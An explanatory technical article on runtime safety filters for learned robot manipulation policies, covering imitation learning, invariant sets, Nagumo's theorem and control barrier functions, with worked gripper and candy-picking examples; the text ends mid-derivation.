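# Runtime safe-set filters for learned robot policies: invariant sets, recovery steering and the evidence for them

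## Learned manipulation policies and the filters that check them

A manipulation policy is a program that turns what a robot senses into commands for its arm and gripper. Many policies are learned. Engineers record a person doing the task and train a neural network to reproduce the motions. These policies can do delicate work, but they fail, sometimes because an object is a few centimetres from where it was in the recordings. A runtime filter is a second program that sits between the policy and the motors. It checks each command during execution and replaces or changes those it scores as unsafe. The policy it checks is called the nominal policy, written π.

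Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, built a filter for an arm with a wrist camera that must pick one red candy from a cluttered table. They guided the arm through the pick by hand 45 times and trained a policy on the recordings. Then they moved the objects by up to 5 cm and turned them by up to 30°. In 200 simulated runs, the policy succeeded 20% of the time without the filter. It typically failed by grasping at the wrong angle or slightly to one side, choosing the wrong candy, or never reaching the goal.

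### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning means training a controller from examples of somebody doing the task. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as ordinary supervised learning data. Each recording breaks down into pairs of an observation oₜ (what the sensors delivered at step t) and the action aₜ that the demonstrator took. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means maximising

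Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

over all the pairs. The formula contains no term for whether the candy ends up in the gripper, so a policy can do well on it and still fail the task.

A visuomotor policy takes camera images as its main input and outputs arm commands, such as small displacements of the gripper. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the two dominant methods of producing those commands. The policy starts with random numbers in place of an action sequence. A network uses the current images to estimate the noise in those numbers, and the program removes part of it. After a fixed number of rounds, the result is a usable action sequence.

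A flow-matching policy also turns noise into an action, but it does so by following a learned velocity field. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training. A noise sample z and a recorded action a are blended as t·a + (1 − t)·z, for a random t between 0 and 1, and a network learns to predict the velocity a − z at that point. At run time, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity for a few steps, nine in that paper's experiments. According to *Flowing With Purpose* (2026), flow matching needs fewer steps than diffusion, runs faster and has become the state of the art.

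Because both methods start from noise, the same image can lead to different actions on different runs. Chi and colleagues considered this a main strength because a demonstrator may push a block from the left or the right, and a policy should be able to represent both. Pan and colleagues tested whether this ability explains the methods' performance, using 28 benchmarks, and found little support for the idea. Plain regression networks with the same architecture did about as well on most tasks and fell behind only on those that demanded high precision. Even on Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task, setting the noise to zero gave 78% success, compared with 80% with random noise. Fixing the noise is convenient for filter designers because the policy then proposes exactly one action for each observation. Ahmed and Begum designed their filter for policies of this kind.

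### Action chunks

Most current policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of commands, and the robot executes part or all of it before the policy processes a new image. Within a chunk the robot runs open-loop, meaning no new observation influences the commands. The candy policy uses chunks of four commands at 20 commands a second, so each image determines a fifth of a second of motion.

Acting on older images can raise a policy's success rate. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared policies on LIBERO-90, a suite of 90 simulated tasks. Single-step policies succeeded in 68.9% of runs, and chunked policies, which commit to a sequence of actions, succeeded in 89.2%. Policies that computed a new action at every step, but from an image taken several steps earlier, reached 94.0%, so the benefit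 on those tasks did not come from committing to a sequence.

Lazzati and colleagues trace part of the gain to human pauses. People opening a drawer pause at the handle, and the image hardly changes while they do, so a single-step policy cannot tell how long to wait. An older image also tends to show the robot closer to the demonstrated path, before later errors accumulate. On Tool-Hang, delay alone was not enough to match chunking, with delayed policies reaching 51.6% and chunked ones 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to an averaging effect, because a chunked policy learns to predict the same action from several time lags.

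### Why learned policies fail

Small errors accumulate. One command is slightly off, the gripper ends up a little away from any demonstrated position, the next picture is a little unfamiliar, and the next command is worse. The recordings offer scant guidance on how to come back, because a skilled demonstrator rarely strays. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, express the problem by comparing the policy's error along the demonstrator's own paths with its error when it drives the robot itself. Errors compound exponentially if, up to a constant factor,

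error when driving ≥ Cᵀ × error on the demonstrator's paths, with C > 1,

where T is the number of steps.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that this can happen even when the effect of a disturbance dies out quickly by itself and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. The result applies to every algorithm that learns only from expert recordings and returns a smooth, deterministic policy that reacts only to the current state. It does not apply to chunked policies or to recordings that cover a wide enough spread of situations.

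The size of the effect depends heavily on the system. In the worst case that Lazzati and colleagues construct, the error of a single-step policy grows as 2ᴴ over H steps, while chunks of k steps reduce the bound to (k + 1)^(H/k). Over 20 steps, chunks of ten reduce the factor from about a million to 121. If the commands are target positions that the arm reaches almost exactly, the growth is closer to the square of the number of steps. The candy policy commands displacements, so this slower rate does not directly apply to it.

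Even without drift, objects may stand where no demonstration had them. Such a situation is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the policy's training data. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, includes tests of general-purpose policies on two simple tasks with displaced objects. The strongest model, π0.5, succeeded in 95% of runs with displacements of up to 10 cm and up to 20 cm, and in 62.5% with displacements of up to 30 cm. Another model, π0-FAST, fell from 55% to 35% over the same range. The tasks differ from candy picking, but these results suggest that a failure at 5 cm reflects the particular policy, trained on 45 demonstrations, as much as learned policies in general.

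An unfamiliar camera view often reduces performance more. The policy in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) succeeded in 49 of 50 real-world trials, but in only 11 of 50 after the camera was rotated by about 13°. With the rotated camera, it failed every trial that required placing an object or pressing a button. In the RoboLab tests, π0.5 fell to 60% when the wrist camera moved, compared with 85% when the external camera moved. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), π0.5 lost 16.0 percentage points when camera poses changed, while a policy designed for such changes lost only 0.8.

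Dim light seems to matter less. The policy that failed when the camera was rotated still succeeded in 46 of 50 trials when the light fell from about 300 lux to 27. But such tests may be easier than they look. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), a real-robot comparison of four policies, the recorded images were barely darker because the cameras had compensated for most of the change.

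Newer policies have narrowed some of these gaps, but good results under familiar conditions are still a poor guide to results under changed ones. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark that alters simulated tasks along seven dimensions, the OpenVLA-OFT policy succeeded in 31.9% of runs when the robot started from a different pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 96.2% on the same kind of change and 87.8% overall, against 98.2% on the unaltered tasks. Viewpoint shifts and large rearrangements of the scene remained difficult. A different model, in *RoboSeed* (2026), fell from 96.75% on the unaltered tasks to 80.03% on the altered ones without further training.

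### The filter loop

A filter works inside the robot's control cycle. For the candy arm, one pass goes as follows.

1. The wrist camera delivers an image with depth, and the joints report their positions.
2. The policy proposes an action, for example a small movement down and to the left. If a chunk is under way, the proposal is the next command in it.
3. The filter computes a score for this action in this situation. Ahmed and Begum use a learned function Q, whose sign indicates whether the task is likely to succeed from here.
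4. If Q ≥ 0, the filter passes the action unchanged. If Q < 0, it searches for a nearby action with a better score.
5. The arm executes the result, and the cycle starts again.

At 20 commands a second, each pass must finish within 50 milliseconds. Ahmed and Begum report that scoring and correction take 2.8 milliseconds. The image processing that feeds the score runs separately, ten times a second, so two successive commands use the same visual information.

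The idea is older than learned manipulation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines the filter as a function that takes the state and the desired command and returns the actual command. The actual command must keep the system within its constraints and, as far as that allows, stay close to the desired one. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) describes an ideal filter that considers all future command signals that respect the constraints forever and chooses the one with the smallest total deviation from the desired signal. Engineers can rarely compute this choice because they do not know the future desired commands, and from some starting states no signal respects the constraints forever. Practical filters work step by step to keep the robot in a control-invariant set, which is a set of states where some allowed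 action always keeps the robot inside.

Hobbs and colleagues stress that such a filter does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers can change the controller without verifying the filter again. A learned score weakens this advantage. Ahmed and Begum fit Q to the successes and failures of one fixed policy, so a different policy would need a new Q.

Filtering is also more complicated when the policy outputs commands in chunks. If the filter changes the second command in a chunk, the third and fourth start from a position the policy did not compute them for. The filter can check these remaining commands against newer observations, but the policy produces no new commands until the chunk ends.

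### Monitors, fallback controllers and retraining

A monitor also computes a score, but it only raises an alarm. A monitor on the candy arm might turn on a warning light while the gripper moves towards the wrong candy. A person or another program then has to respond in time.

One kind of safety filter hands control to a fallback controller. In the general rule given by Wabersich and colleagues, the filter passes the desired command while the state is inside a known safe set and switches to the fallback controller at the set's boundary. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Unlike a filter that corrects the policy's action, this design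 ignores the policy's proposal after the switch. That suits an aircraft, because pulling up is nearly always right near the ground. The obvious fallback for the candy arm is to stop, but then it fails to move the candy off the table.

Retraining changes the policy itself. In one approach, the learned policy drives the robot, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches, and engineers add these examples to the training data. Another approach adds noise to the demonstrator's commands during recording, so that the data include recoveries from small errors. Zhang and colleagues show in theory that such noise can prevent errors from compounding exponentially, without repeatedly querying the expert. Extra training signals can also help. *ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to infer the positions of the gripper and objects relative to the camera. The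 policy reached 68.1% on four real-robot tasks, compared with 3.1% for behaviour cloning from a fixed view.

When the cause of failure is known in advance, such as a camera that may move, retraining is the more direct remedy. A filter does not change the network's weights and acts during the current run, so it can respond to a candy that has just rolled aside, provided its score is still reliable for the new position. Ahmed and Begum found that their filter's score was unreliable when objects lay outside the range covered in training.

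### Two meanings of "safe"

Papers on these filters use "safe" to mean either that the robot avoids doing harm, such as hitting someone or spilling something, or that the task will succeed. Hobbs and colleagues cover both in one definition, which lists human injury and property damage alongside mission failure.

Wabersich and colleagues use "safety" to mean avoiding harm. They require the state and the commands to stay within set limits at all times, and an arm that starts within the limits and stands still can meet that requirement indefinitely. Ahmed and Begum use the word to mean success, and their aim is "task success assurance", the assurance that the robot will carry out the task as learned from the demonstrations. The two meanings coincide when failure is itself harmful, as in Ahmed and Begum's example of a glass that breaks because of a bad grasp.

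In candy picking, task success and safety can easily diverge. If the filter finds no acceptable action and the arm halts above the table, nothing breaks and nobody gets hurt, but the red candy hasn't been picked up. If the arm strikes the hand of a bystander reaching across the table, then continues and lifts the red candy, the task has succeeded and a person may be injured. Ahmed and Begum's score combines whether the candy is in view, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether a good grasp is within reach. None of these measures the distance between the arm and a hand.

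Success rates can hide the same problem. RoboLab defines success by the final arrangement of the objects, and in one of its successful episodes the robot grasped the wrong object along the way. The benchmark therefore records wrong grasps, drops and gripper collisions separately.

Joint success is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task and breaks no constraint. It can't be calculated from the separate rates for each. If a robot completes the task in 90% of episodes and breaks no constraint in 90%, its joint success can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how many of the episodes in which it breaks a constraint are also ones in which it fails the task.

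## Invariant sets and Nagumo's condition

Suppose a gripper is 1 cm above a table and moving down at 0.4 m/s, and its motors can slow it by at most 2 m/s². Even with full braking, it will hit the table 27 milliseconds later at about 0.35 m/s. A filter has to act earlier, while some command can still prevent the failure. Control theory uses invariant sets to describe the states where this is possible.

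Two numbers make up the gripper's state s: its height d above the table and its downward speed v. Control engineers usually write the action as u. Here u is the upward acceleration, which can take any value between −a and a, with a = 2 m/s². With a dot for "rate of change of", the motion follows

ḋ = −v and v̇ = −u.

The example assumes that the policy commands this acceleration directly.

### Failure sets, safe sets and the viability kernel

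The failure set contains the states where the harm has already happened. For the gripper, these are the states with d < 0, where it has pushed into the table. Hobbs and colleagues call the remaining states, with d ≥ 0, the constraint set. In some of these, failure can no longer be avoided. Kalisiak and van de Panne make the same distinction in *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes* for a rocket that must land softly with limited thrust. The rocket may have crashed, be in the air but moving too fast to stop in time, or still be able to land softly.

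A set is forward invariant if the system never leaves it after starting inside. Invariance depends on both the robot and its controller, so the same gripper has different invariant sets under different controllers. From 0.4 m/s, a cautious controller that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 8 cm to stop, while one that brakes at the full 2 m/s² needs 4 cm. If the controller is a learned policy, the set depends on how that policy behaves.

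Control invariance depends on the allowed actions and not on any particular controller. The set d ≥ 0 is not control-invariant, because no allowed action keeps the gripper at 1 cm from hitting the table. A body that slows at rate a covers a distance of v²/(2a) before it stops, which suggests the set

d ≥ v²/(2a) while the gripper moves down, and d ≥ 0 otherwise.

This set is control-invariant, since full braking always stops the gripper in time. It is also the viability kernel, the largest control-invariant subset of the constraint set d ≥ 0, because a gripper outside it cannot stop before hitting the table. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same formula for a vehicle approaching a wall.

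### Computing the kernel step by step

Few robots have a stopping distance that fits in one line of algebra. For the others, engineers can compute the kernel numerically. They start from a margin function l(s), which is negative exactly when the robot has failed. For the gripper, l(s) = d. The safety value function V(s) is the lowest margin that the robot will have from now on if it acts as well as possible:

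V(s₀) = max over all action sequences of min(l(s₀), l(s₁), l(s₂), …).

The present margin l(s₀) does not depend on any future action, so it can come out of the maximum. What remains is the best achievable value from the next state. If f(s, u) is the state that follows s after action u, the definition becomes

V(s) = min( l(s), max over u of V(f(s, u)) ).

The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the viability kernel. Wabersich and colleagues give the continuous-time form of this equation, a Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality. Without the maximum, the equation gives the value of each action, Q(s, u) = min(l(s), V(f(s, u))). If a fixed policy chooses every action, the same calculation gives the value under that policy instead of the best achievable value.

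To solve the equation, a program starts with V equal to l and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each pass extends the lookahead by one control step. The table shows the results for a gripper that moves down at 0.4 m/s and receives a command every 50 milliseconds. The best action is full braking throughout, which reduces the speed by 0.1 m/s at each step.

| Passes | Time looked ahead | V from 5 cm | V from 3 cm |
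|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ms | 5.00 cm | 3.00 cm |
| 1 | 50 ms | 3.25 cm | 1.25 cm |
| 2 | 100 ms | 2.00 cm | 0.00 cm |
| 3 | 150 ms | 1.25 cm | −0.75 cm |
| 4 | 200 ms | 1.00 cm | −1.00 cm |

Further passes change nothing, because the gripper has stopped or has already hit the table. The final values match the stopping-distance formula, d − v²/(2a). A gripper starting at 3 cm looks safe for the first 100 milliseconds, so a filter with a shorter horizon would miss the collision.

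The starting point matters because the equation can have more than one solution. If no state on the grid has a margin below −10 cm, the constant V = −10 cm satisfies the equation everywhere, although it does not describe a real gripper. Wabersich and colleagues note the same problem in continuous time and suggest fixing it with a finite horizon or a discount on the future.

The amount of computation is a harder problem. With 100 grid values for each number in the state, the gripper needs 10,000 grid points. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, so it would need 10²⁸. Kalisiak and van de Panne avoided a grid by labelling randomly chosen states as viable or lost and giving each new state the label of its nearest neighbour. Such a classifier sometimes labels viable states as lost, which makes the filter more cautious than necessary. It also sometimes labels lost states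 as viable, which can lead the robot into a failure that it can no longer avoid. For that case, they chose the command that kept the predicted path outside the viable region for the shortest time.

### Nagumo's theorem

Checking whether a proposed set is invariant is easier than computing the largest invariant set. A robot that moves continuously has to cross the boundary of a set to leave it. If the motion at every boundary point is inward or along the boundary, the robot should not be able to cross. Mitio Nagumo turned this idea into a theorem in 1942.

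In the form that Wabersich and colleagues give, the set S consists of the states where some function h(s) is at least zero, and the robot with its controller moves as ṡ = F(s). The theorem assumes that

- h has a continuous gradient ∇h, and this gradient is not zero anywhere on the boundary;
- S has an interior, so it is more than a line or a point;
- exactly one motion follows from each starting state.

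Under these assumptions, S is forward invariant if and only if

ḣ = ∇h(s) · F(s) ≥ 0 at every state with h(s) = 0.

For the descending gripper, take h = d − v²/(2a), the height minus the stopping distance. Its rate of change is

ḣ = ḋ − (v/a)·v̇ = −v + (v/a)·u = v(u/a − 1).

Under full braking, u = a and ḣ = 0. At 4 cm and 0.4 m/s, the gripper's height and stopping distance both shrink at 0.4 m/s, so the state moves along the boundary until the gripper stops at the table's surface. With 1.5 m/s² of braking, the stopping distance would shrink at only 0.3 m/s, and the state would leave the set. Full braking is therefore the only command that keeps the state in the set from this part of the boundary. If the controller holds the same upward acceleration after the gripper stops, the gripper rises, so the condition also holds where v ≤ 0. The gradient of h is never zero and the motion is unique,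 so the set is forward invariant under this controller.

Nagumo's original paper separates two claims that the modern version combines. Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, made it available in English. Its first theorem assumes only that the motion law F is continuous and the set is closed. It compares F with the average velocity of short moves within the set. If, from every point of the set, arbitrarily short moves can match F as closely as one likes, then at least one motion stays inside for a while. A later theorem adds a limit on how fast F can change just outside the set: for some constant K,

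|F(x) − F(x*)| ≤ K·|x − x*|,

where x is a point outside and x* is the nearest point of the set. With this limit, every motion stays inside.

A one-dimensional example shows why the limit matters. Let ẋ = √|x|, and let the set be x ≤ 0, so that h = −x. At the boundary point x = 0 the velocity is zero, which is not outward, so the test passes. A motion starting there can stay at zero forever, but it can also follow x = t²/4, which leaves the set immediately. This second motion satisfies the equation because its velocity, t/2, equals √(t²/4). The example violates Nagumo's added limit, which would require √x ≤ K·x for every small positive x. At x = 0.0001, K would have to be at least 100, and the required K grows without bound as x approaches zero.

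When several motions can follow from one state, mathematicians distinguish sets that at least one motion stays in from sets that every motion stays in (Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel, *Some converse Lyapunov-like results for strong forward invariance*). A safety claim requires the second kind.

The gradient assumption prevents a different error. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) discusses the function h = x³ with the motion ẋ = −1. The set is x ≥ 0, and x leaves it by decreasing through zero. Yet the test passes, because ḣ = −3x² is zero at the boundary. The gradient of h is zero there, so ḣ would be zero whichever way x moved. The same could happen with a score fitted to data if it levels off near zero.

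### Why a boundary test fails at 20 commands a second

A digital controller that issues 20 commands a second measures the state, chooses a command and holds it for 50 milliseconds, so the state can cross the boundary between measurements. Suppose the gripper is at 5 cm and moving down at 0.4 m/s. Its stopping distance is 4 cm, so h = 1 cm and the state is inside the set. A test applied only at the boundary allows any command here. If the policy's command keeps the speed constant, the gripper moves 2 cm before the next measurement. It is then at 3 cm, h is −1 cm, and it will collide at 0.2 m/s even under full braking.

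Enforcing the constraint only at the boundary also makes a filter a poor controller when measurements are frequent. Konda and colleagues point out that the constraint then applies only on a vanishingly thin part of the state space. The command can jump as the robot reaches the boundary, and small sensor or model errors can trigger or suppress the jump. Wabersich and colleagues note that, in theory, a filter that switches controllers at the boundary might also switch infinitely often in a finite time. Their remedy is to keep the safe controller active for a short interval after each switch.

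### The barrier condition

A filter can act earlier by restricting the motion throughout the set. The simplest such rule requires ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, but it would stop every descent of the gripper, even one that starts a metre above the table. While the gripper moves down, ḣ = v(u/a − 1), which is at least zero only under full braking.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a less restrictive rule, which lets h decrease but limits how fast:

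ḣ ≥ −α·h,

with α a positive constant in units of one per second. Their general version allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. On the boundary the right-hand side is zero, and the rule becomes Nagumo's condition.

To see that the rule keeps h from becoming negative, multiply h by e^(αt) and take the rate of change:

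d/dt ( e^(αt)·h ) = e^(αt)·( ḣ + α·h ) ≥ 0.

The product h(t)·e^(αt) never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt). If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. With α = 5 per second, h can fall by at most 22% in 50 milliseconds.

This argument doesn't assume a non-zero gradient or a unique motion, and the rule excludes both of the misleading examples. With h = x³ and ẋ = −1, the rule requires x ≥ 3/α for every positive x, which is false close to zero however large α is. With ẋ = √|x|, the rule fails for −1/α² < x < 0. In both cases h falls too fast just inside the boundary, which a test applied only on the boundary can't detect.

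If sensor noise pushes the robot slightly outside the set, h is negative and must increase to satisfy the rule. A controller that also meets the rule outside the set therefore drives the robot back, which Ames and colleagues regard as an important practical benefit. The actuators must be strong enough to do this.

A function h is a control barrier function if some allowed action satisfies the rule at every state under consideration. For the descending gripper, the rule becomes

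v(u/a − 1) ≥ −α·h, or u ≥ a(1 − α·h/v).

Inside the set h is not negative, so the lowest permitted acceleration is never more than a, and the motors can always deliver it.

The height alone would not have worked as h, because its rate of change, −v, does not contain u, so no command can affect it at that instant. Ames and colleagues handle position limits by also constraining the second rate of change. For the gripper at 5 cm and 0.4 m/s, the gentlest setting that this method permits requires a braking acceleration of 3.2 m/s². The motors cannot supply that, although 1.6 m/s² would stop the gripper in time. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) handles such limits by shrinking the original set to one that the available inputs can keep invariant. The function d − v²/(2a) already accounts for the motor limit.

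### The smallest sufficient change to the action

Many actions may satisfy the rule, and the filter should choose the one closest to what the policy proposed. For robots whose motion depends linearly on the command, the rate of change of h has the form ḣ = A + B·u. Here A is the rate with no command, and B gives the effect of each component of the command. The filter then solves

minimise ½‖u − u_π‖² subject to A + B·u ≥ −α·h,

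where u_π is the nominal policy's proposal. This is a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a squared cost and linear constraints, and computers solve small ones very quickly. With one constraint and no motor limits, the answer has a closed form. If the proposal satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it. Otherwise the filter moves the command in the direction of B, just far enough to remove the shortfall:

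u = u_π + B·( −α·h − A − B·u_π ) / ‖B‖².

For the gripper at 5 cm and 0.4 m/s with α = 5, A is −0.4 and B is v/a = 0.2. The policy proposes constant speed, u_π = 0, which gives ḣ = −0.4 m/s. The rule requires ḣ ≥ −5 × 0.01 = −0.05 m/s, so the proposal falls short by 0.35 m/s. Dividing this shortfall by B gives u = 1.75 m/s². The next table repeats the calculation at other heights, with the same speed and proposal.

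| Height | h | Lowest permitted u | Filter's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 16 cm | −2.00 m/s² | 0 (unchanged) |
| 12 cm | 8 cm | 0 | 0 (unchanged) |
| 10 cm | 6 cm | 0.50 m/s² | 0.50 m/s² |
| 5 cm | 1 cm | 1.75 m/s² | 1.75 m/s² |
| 4 cm | 0 cm | 2.00 m/s² | 2.00 m/s² |
| 3 cm | −1 cm | 2.25 m/s² | none within the limit |

At 0.4 m/s the filter starts to brake below 12 cm and brakes harder the lower the height, so there is no sudden switch. With α = 1 it would start at 44 cm, and with α = 20 at 6 cm. With a small α, the filter interferes with the policy earlier but leaves more room for error. In the last row the programme has no solution. Full braking is the best remaining command, but it cannot prevent the collision.

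The filter minimises only the change at the current instant. Wabersich and colleagues call such filters myopic, because a slightly larger correction now might avoid several later ones. Filters that plan over a horizon can take this into account, but they need much more computation in each control cycle.

### The time between commands

The derivation of the barrier condition assumes that it holds at every instant, but a filter that issues 20 commands a second can enforce it only when it measures the state. At 5 cm, the correction to 1.75 m/s² still keeps h positive, at about 0.78 cm after 50 milliseconds, whereas the uncorrected command would have taken it to −1 cm. With α = 40, however, the filter would have passed the uncorrected command.

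A small α does not remove the problem either. If the gripper is at rest 4 mm above the table, v = 0 and ḣ is zero whatever the command, so the rule permits even full downward acceleration. After 50 milliseconds, the gripper is 1.5 mm above the table and moving down at 0.1 m/s. It needs 2.5 mm to stop, so it will hit the table even though the filter checked the condition correctly. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) states more generally that satisfying the condition only at the sampling instants is not sufficient for safety. It adds a margin that covers the worst change between two samples. A larger margin requires stronger corrections, so the method looks for the smallest possible margins.

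Another approach predicts the next sample and constrains h itself, without using its rate of change. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with State and Input Dependent* (2024) limits how much h may fall from one sample to the next and adds a margin for the time between them. Suppose that h must keep at least 75% of its value. For the gripper at rest, h may then fall from 4 mm to 3 mm, and downward acceleration is limited to about 0.61 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². No extra margin is needed here because h falls steadily during the step.

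Fast sampling reduces the error but may not remove it. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves a weaker guarantee, that the robot stays within a slightly enlarged set if the error from holding commands is small enough. For the gripper, that would mean planning for a table a few millimetres higher than the real one. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the command rate. In *Applied Safety Critical Control*, Gurriet (2020) derived invariance conditions that include the timing of the control loop, and tested them by running a small vehicle at different loop frequencies to see when the vehicle stayed safe.

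### What the method requires

The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the robot's motion. Suppose the gripper carries a load and can brake at only 1.5 m/s², while the filter assumes 2 m/s². From 0.4 m/s, the gripper needs 5.3 cm to stop, but the filter lets it wait until it is 4 cm from the table before braking. It then hits the table at 0.2 m/s. The filter's calculation would not reveal the error before the impact.

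The filter also needs an accurate, current reading of the state. If the height reading is 1 cm too high, the gripper is at 3 cm when the filter places it at 4 cm, which has the same effect as the load. At this speed, a reading that is 50 milliseconds old is off by 2 cm. Engineers can allow for some of this error by keeping V above a positive threshold instead of zero. Wabersich and colleagues show that every smaller set defined this way is also control-invariant. A threshold of 1 cm would absorb the error in the height reading, but not all of the error from the delay.

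Someone also has to supply a valid h. For the gripper, high-school mechanics is enough to derive one. Ames and colleagues describe a general construction that starts from a known evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and sets h to the lowest margin the robot would have during it. A poor manoeuvre gives a small set, and checking a state may require a simulation. If the equations of motion are polynomials, optimisation software can search for a suitable polynomial h, but Wabersich and colleagues say that finding barrier functions for complex robots remains an open research problem.

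All these requirements are harder to meet for a camera-guided arm that picks candy. The table's height is easy to measure and gives a usable h for avoiding collisions with the table. But for a successful grasp, the state includes the position of every nearby object, the motion includes contact and friction, and no formula gives the set of states from which the arm will still pick up the red candy.

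## What invariance means when the controller is learned

For the candy arm, engineers can replace the missing formula with trials. They put the arm in a state, let the policy run and see what happens. The results apply only to that policy. For example, if the policy is about to close the gripper on the wrong candy, a person with a joystick could still steer the arm to the red one.

### Three nested sets

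Here failure means whatever the margin function counts as failure, whether a collision or a missed grasp. The motion is deterministic, and f(s, a) is again the state that follows s after action a. Three sets of states matter:

- The policy's own safe set, S_π, contains the states from which the robot never fails if π chooses every action.
- The one-correction set, S₁, contains the states in which some action, followed by π from then on, avoids failure.
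- The viability kernel, K, is the largest control-invariant set, in which some sequence of actions avoids failure.

S_π lies inside S₁, which lies inside K. In S_π, the action that avoids failure can be the policy's own, so every state in S_π is also in S₁. In S₁, the corrected action and the policy's later actions form a sequence that avoids failure, so every state in S₁ is also in K. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) calls S_π the feasible region of the policy and K the maximum feasible region. A policy is as safe as it can be when S_π equals K.

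S_π can be much smaller than K. The candy policy succeeded in 20% of runs without the filter, so about a fifth of its starting states were in S_π. With the filter, all 200 of Ahmed and Begum's simulated runs succeeded, so all of their starting states were in K.

### The policy's safety value

To find a correction, the filter needs a score for each action. The kernel calculation used a margin l(s) that depended only on the state. Ahmed and Begum's margin, h(s, a), also depends on the action, because even a small displacement can bring the gripper closer to a good grasp. The policy's safety value is the lowest margin on the path that starts with action a₀ and then follows π:

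Q^π(s₀, a₀) = min( h(s₀, a₀), h(s₁, π(s₁)), h(s₂, π(s₂)), … ),

where s₁ = f(s₀, a₀) and the policy's actions produce every later state. Separating the first term gives

Q^π(s, a) = min( h(s, a), Q^π(s′, π(s′)) ), with s′ = f(s, a).

This is the kernel's equation without the maximum over actions. Ahmed and Begum also multiply the second term by 0.99, which shrinks distant margins but does not change their sign. A state s is in S_π when Q^π(s, π(s)) ≥ 0, and in S₁ when Q^π(s, a) ≥ 0 for at least one allowed action a.

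Suppose that Q^π(s, a) ≥ 0 and the robot takes action a. Both terms of the minimum must then be at least zero. The first term gives h(s, a) ≥ 0, so the action itself causes no failure. The second gives Q^π(s′, π(s′)) ≥ 0, so s′ is in S_π, the policy's own safe set. The same argument, applied to s′ and the action π(s′), shows that the next state is also in S_π, and so on. The policy therefore needs no further correction after the first corrected action.

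With an exact Q^π and no disturbances, a filter would therefore correct at most one action per episode, at the start. Ahmed and Begum report an average of 0.63 ± 0.7 recoveries per simulated candy-picking episode. If every episode had zero or one recovery, the standard deviation could not exceed 0.5, so some episodes must have needed two or more. Either Q^π was inexact or something disturbed the motion.

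The proof also assumes that π depends only on the current state. Action chunks break this assumption, because after a correction the robot still executes the rest of the old chunk. The state must include these remaining commands, or Q^π will describe a path that the robot does not take. A policy that draws fresh noise at each step may also sample an unsafe action later.

Ahmed and Begum define the score Q as an expected value, which averages over possible outcomes. If an action leads to a lowest margin of +1 in 60% of cases and −1 in the other 40%, its score is 0.2, so the filter would pass it even though it fails 40% of the time.

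### A graph with five states

A small example shows how the three sets can differ. The robot has six possible states: A, B, C, D, the goal and failure. The margin is −1 for an action that leads directly to failure and +1 for any other action.

| State | Policy's action leads to | Q^π of that action | Other action leads to | Q^π of that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | goal | +1 | none available | – |
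| A | goal | +1 | none available | – |
| B | failure | −1 | A | +1 |
| C | failure | −1 | D | −1 |
| D | failure | −1 | goal | +1 |

The policy's own safe set is {A, goal}. The one-correction set is {A, B, D, goal}, because a single changed action leads from B to A and from D to the goal. The viability kernel contains all five states, since the robot can go from C to D and then to the goal.

In C, the score of the move to D is

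Q^π(C, move to D) = min( 1, Q^π(D, π(D)) ) = min( 1, −1 ) = −1.

Both actions in C have negative scores, so the filter can pass neither. Ahmed and Begum's filter halts in such a case, although a safe path exists. The score is correct for the policy alone, which would fail from D, but the filter would still be running in D and would correct the policy's action there. Q^π leaves out these later corrections, so a filter that relies on it can stop the robot when two corrections would have kept it safe.

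### Enlarging the policy's safe set

One remedy is to treat the policy and its filter together as a new policy, π⁺, and compute the safety value again. In D, π⁺ moves to the goal, so the move from C to D now has a score of min(1, 1) = 1. Each further round adds the states that need one more correction.

This is the procedure that So, Serlin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, propose. It rests on their proof that the exact safety value of any policy is a barrier function. Write V^π(s) for Q^π(s, π(s)). As the robot follows π, past margins drop out of the minimum, so V^π can stay the same or rise but never fall. Inside S_π, the policy's own action therefore always satisfies the barrier condition

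V̇^π ≥ −α·V^π,

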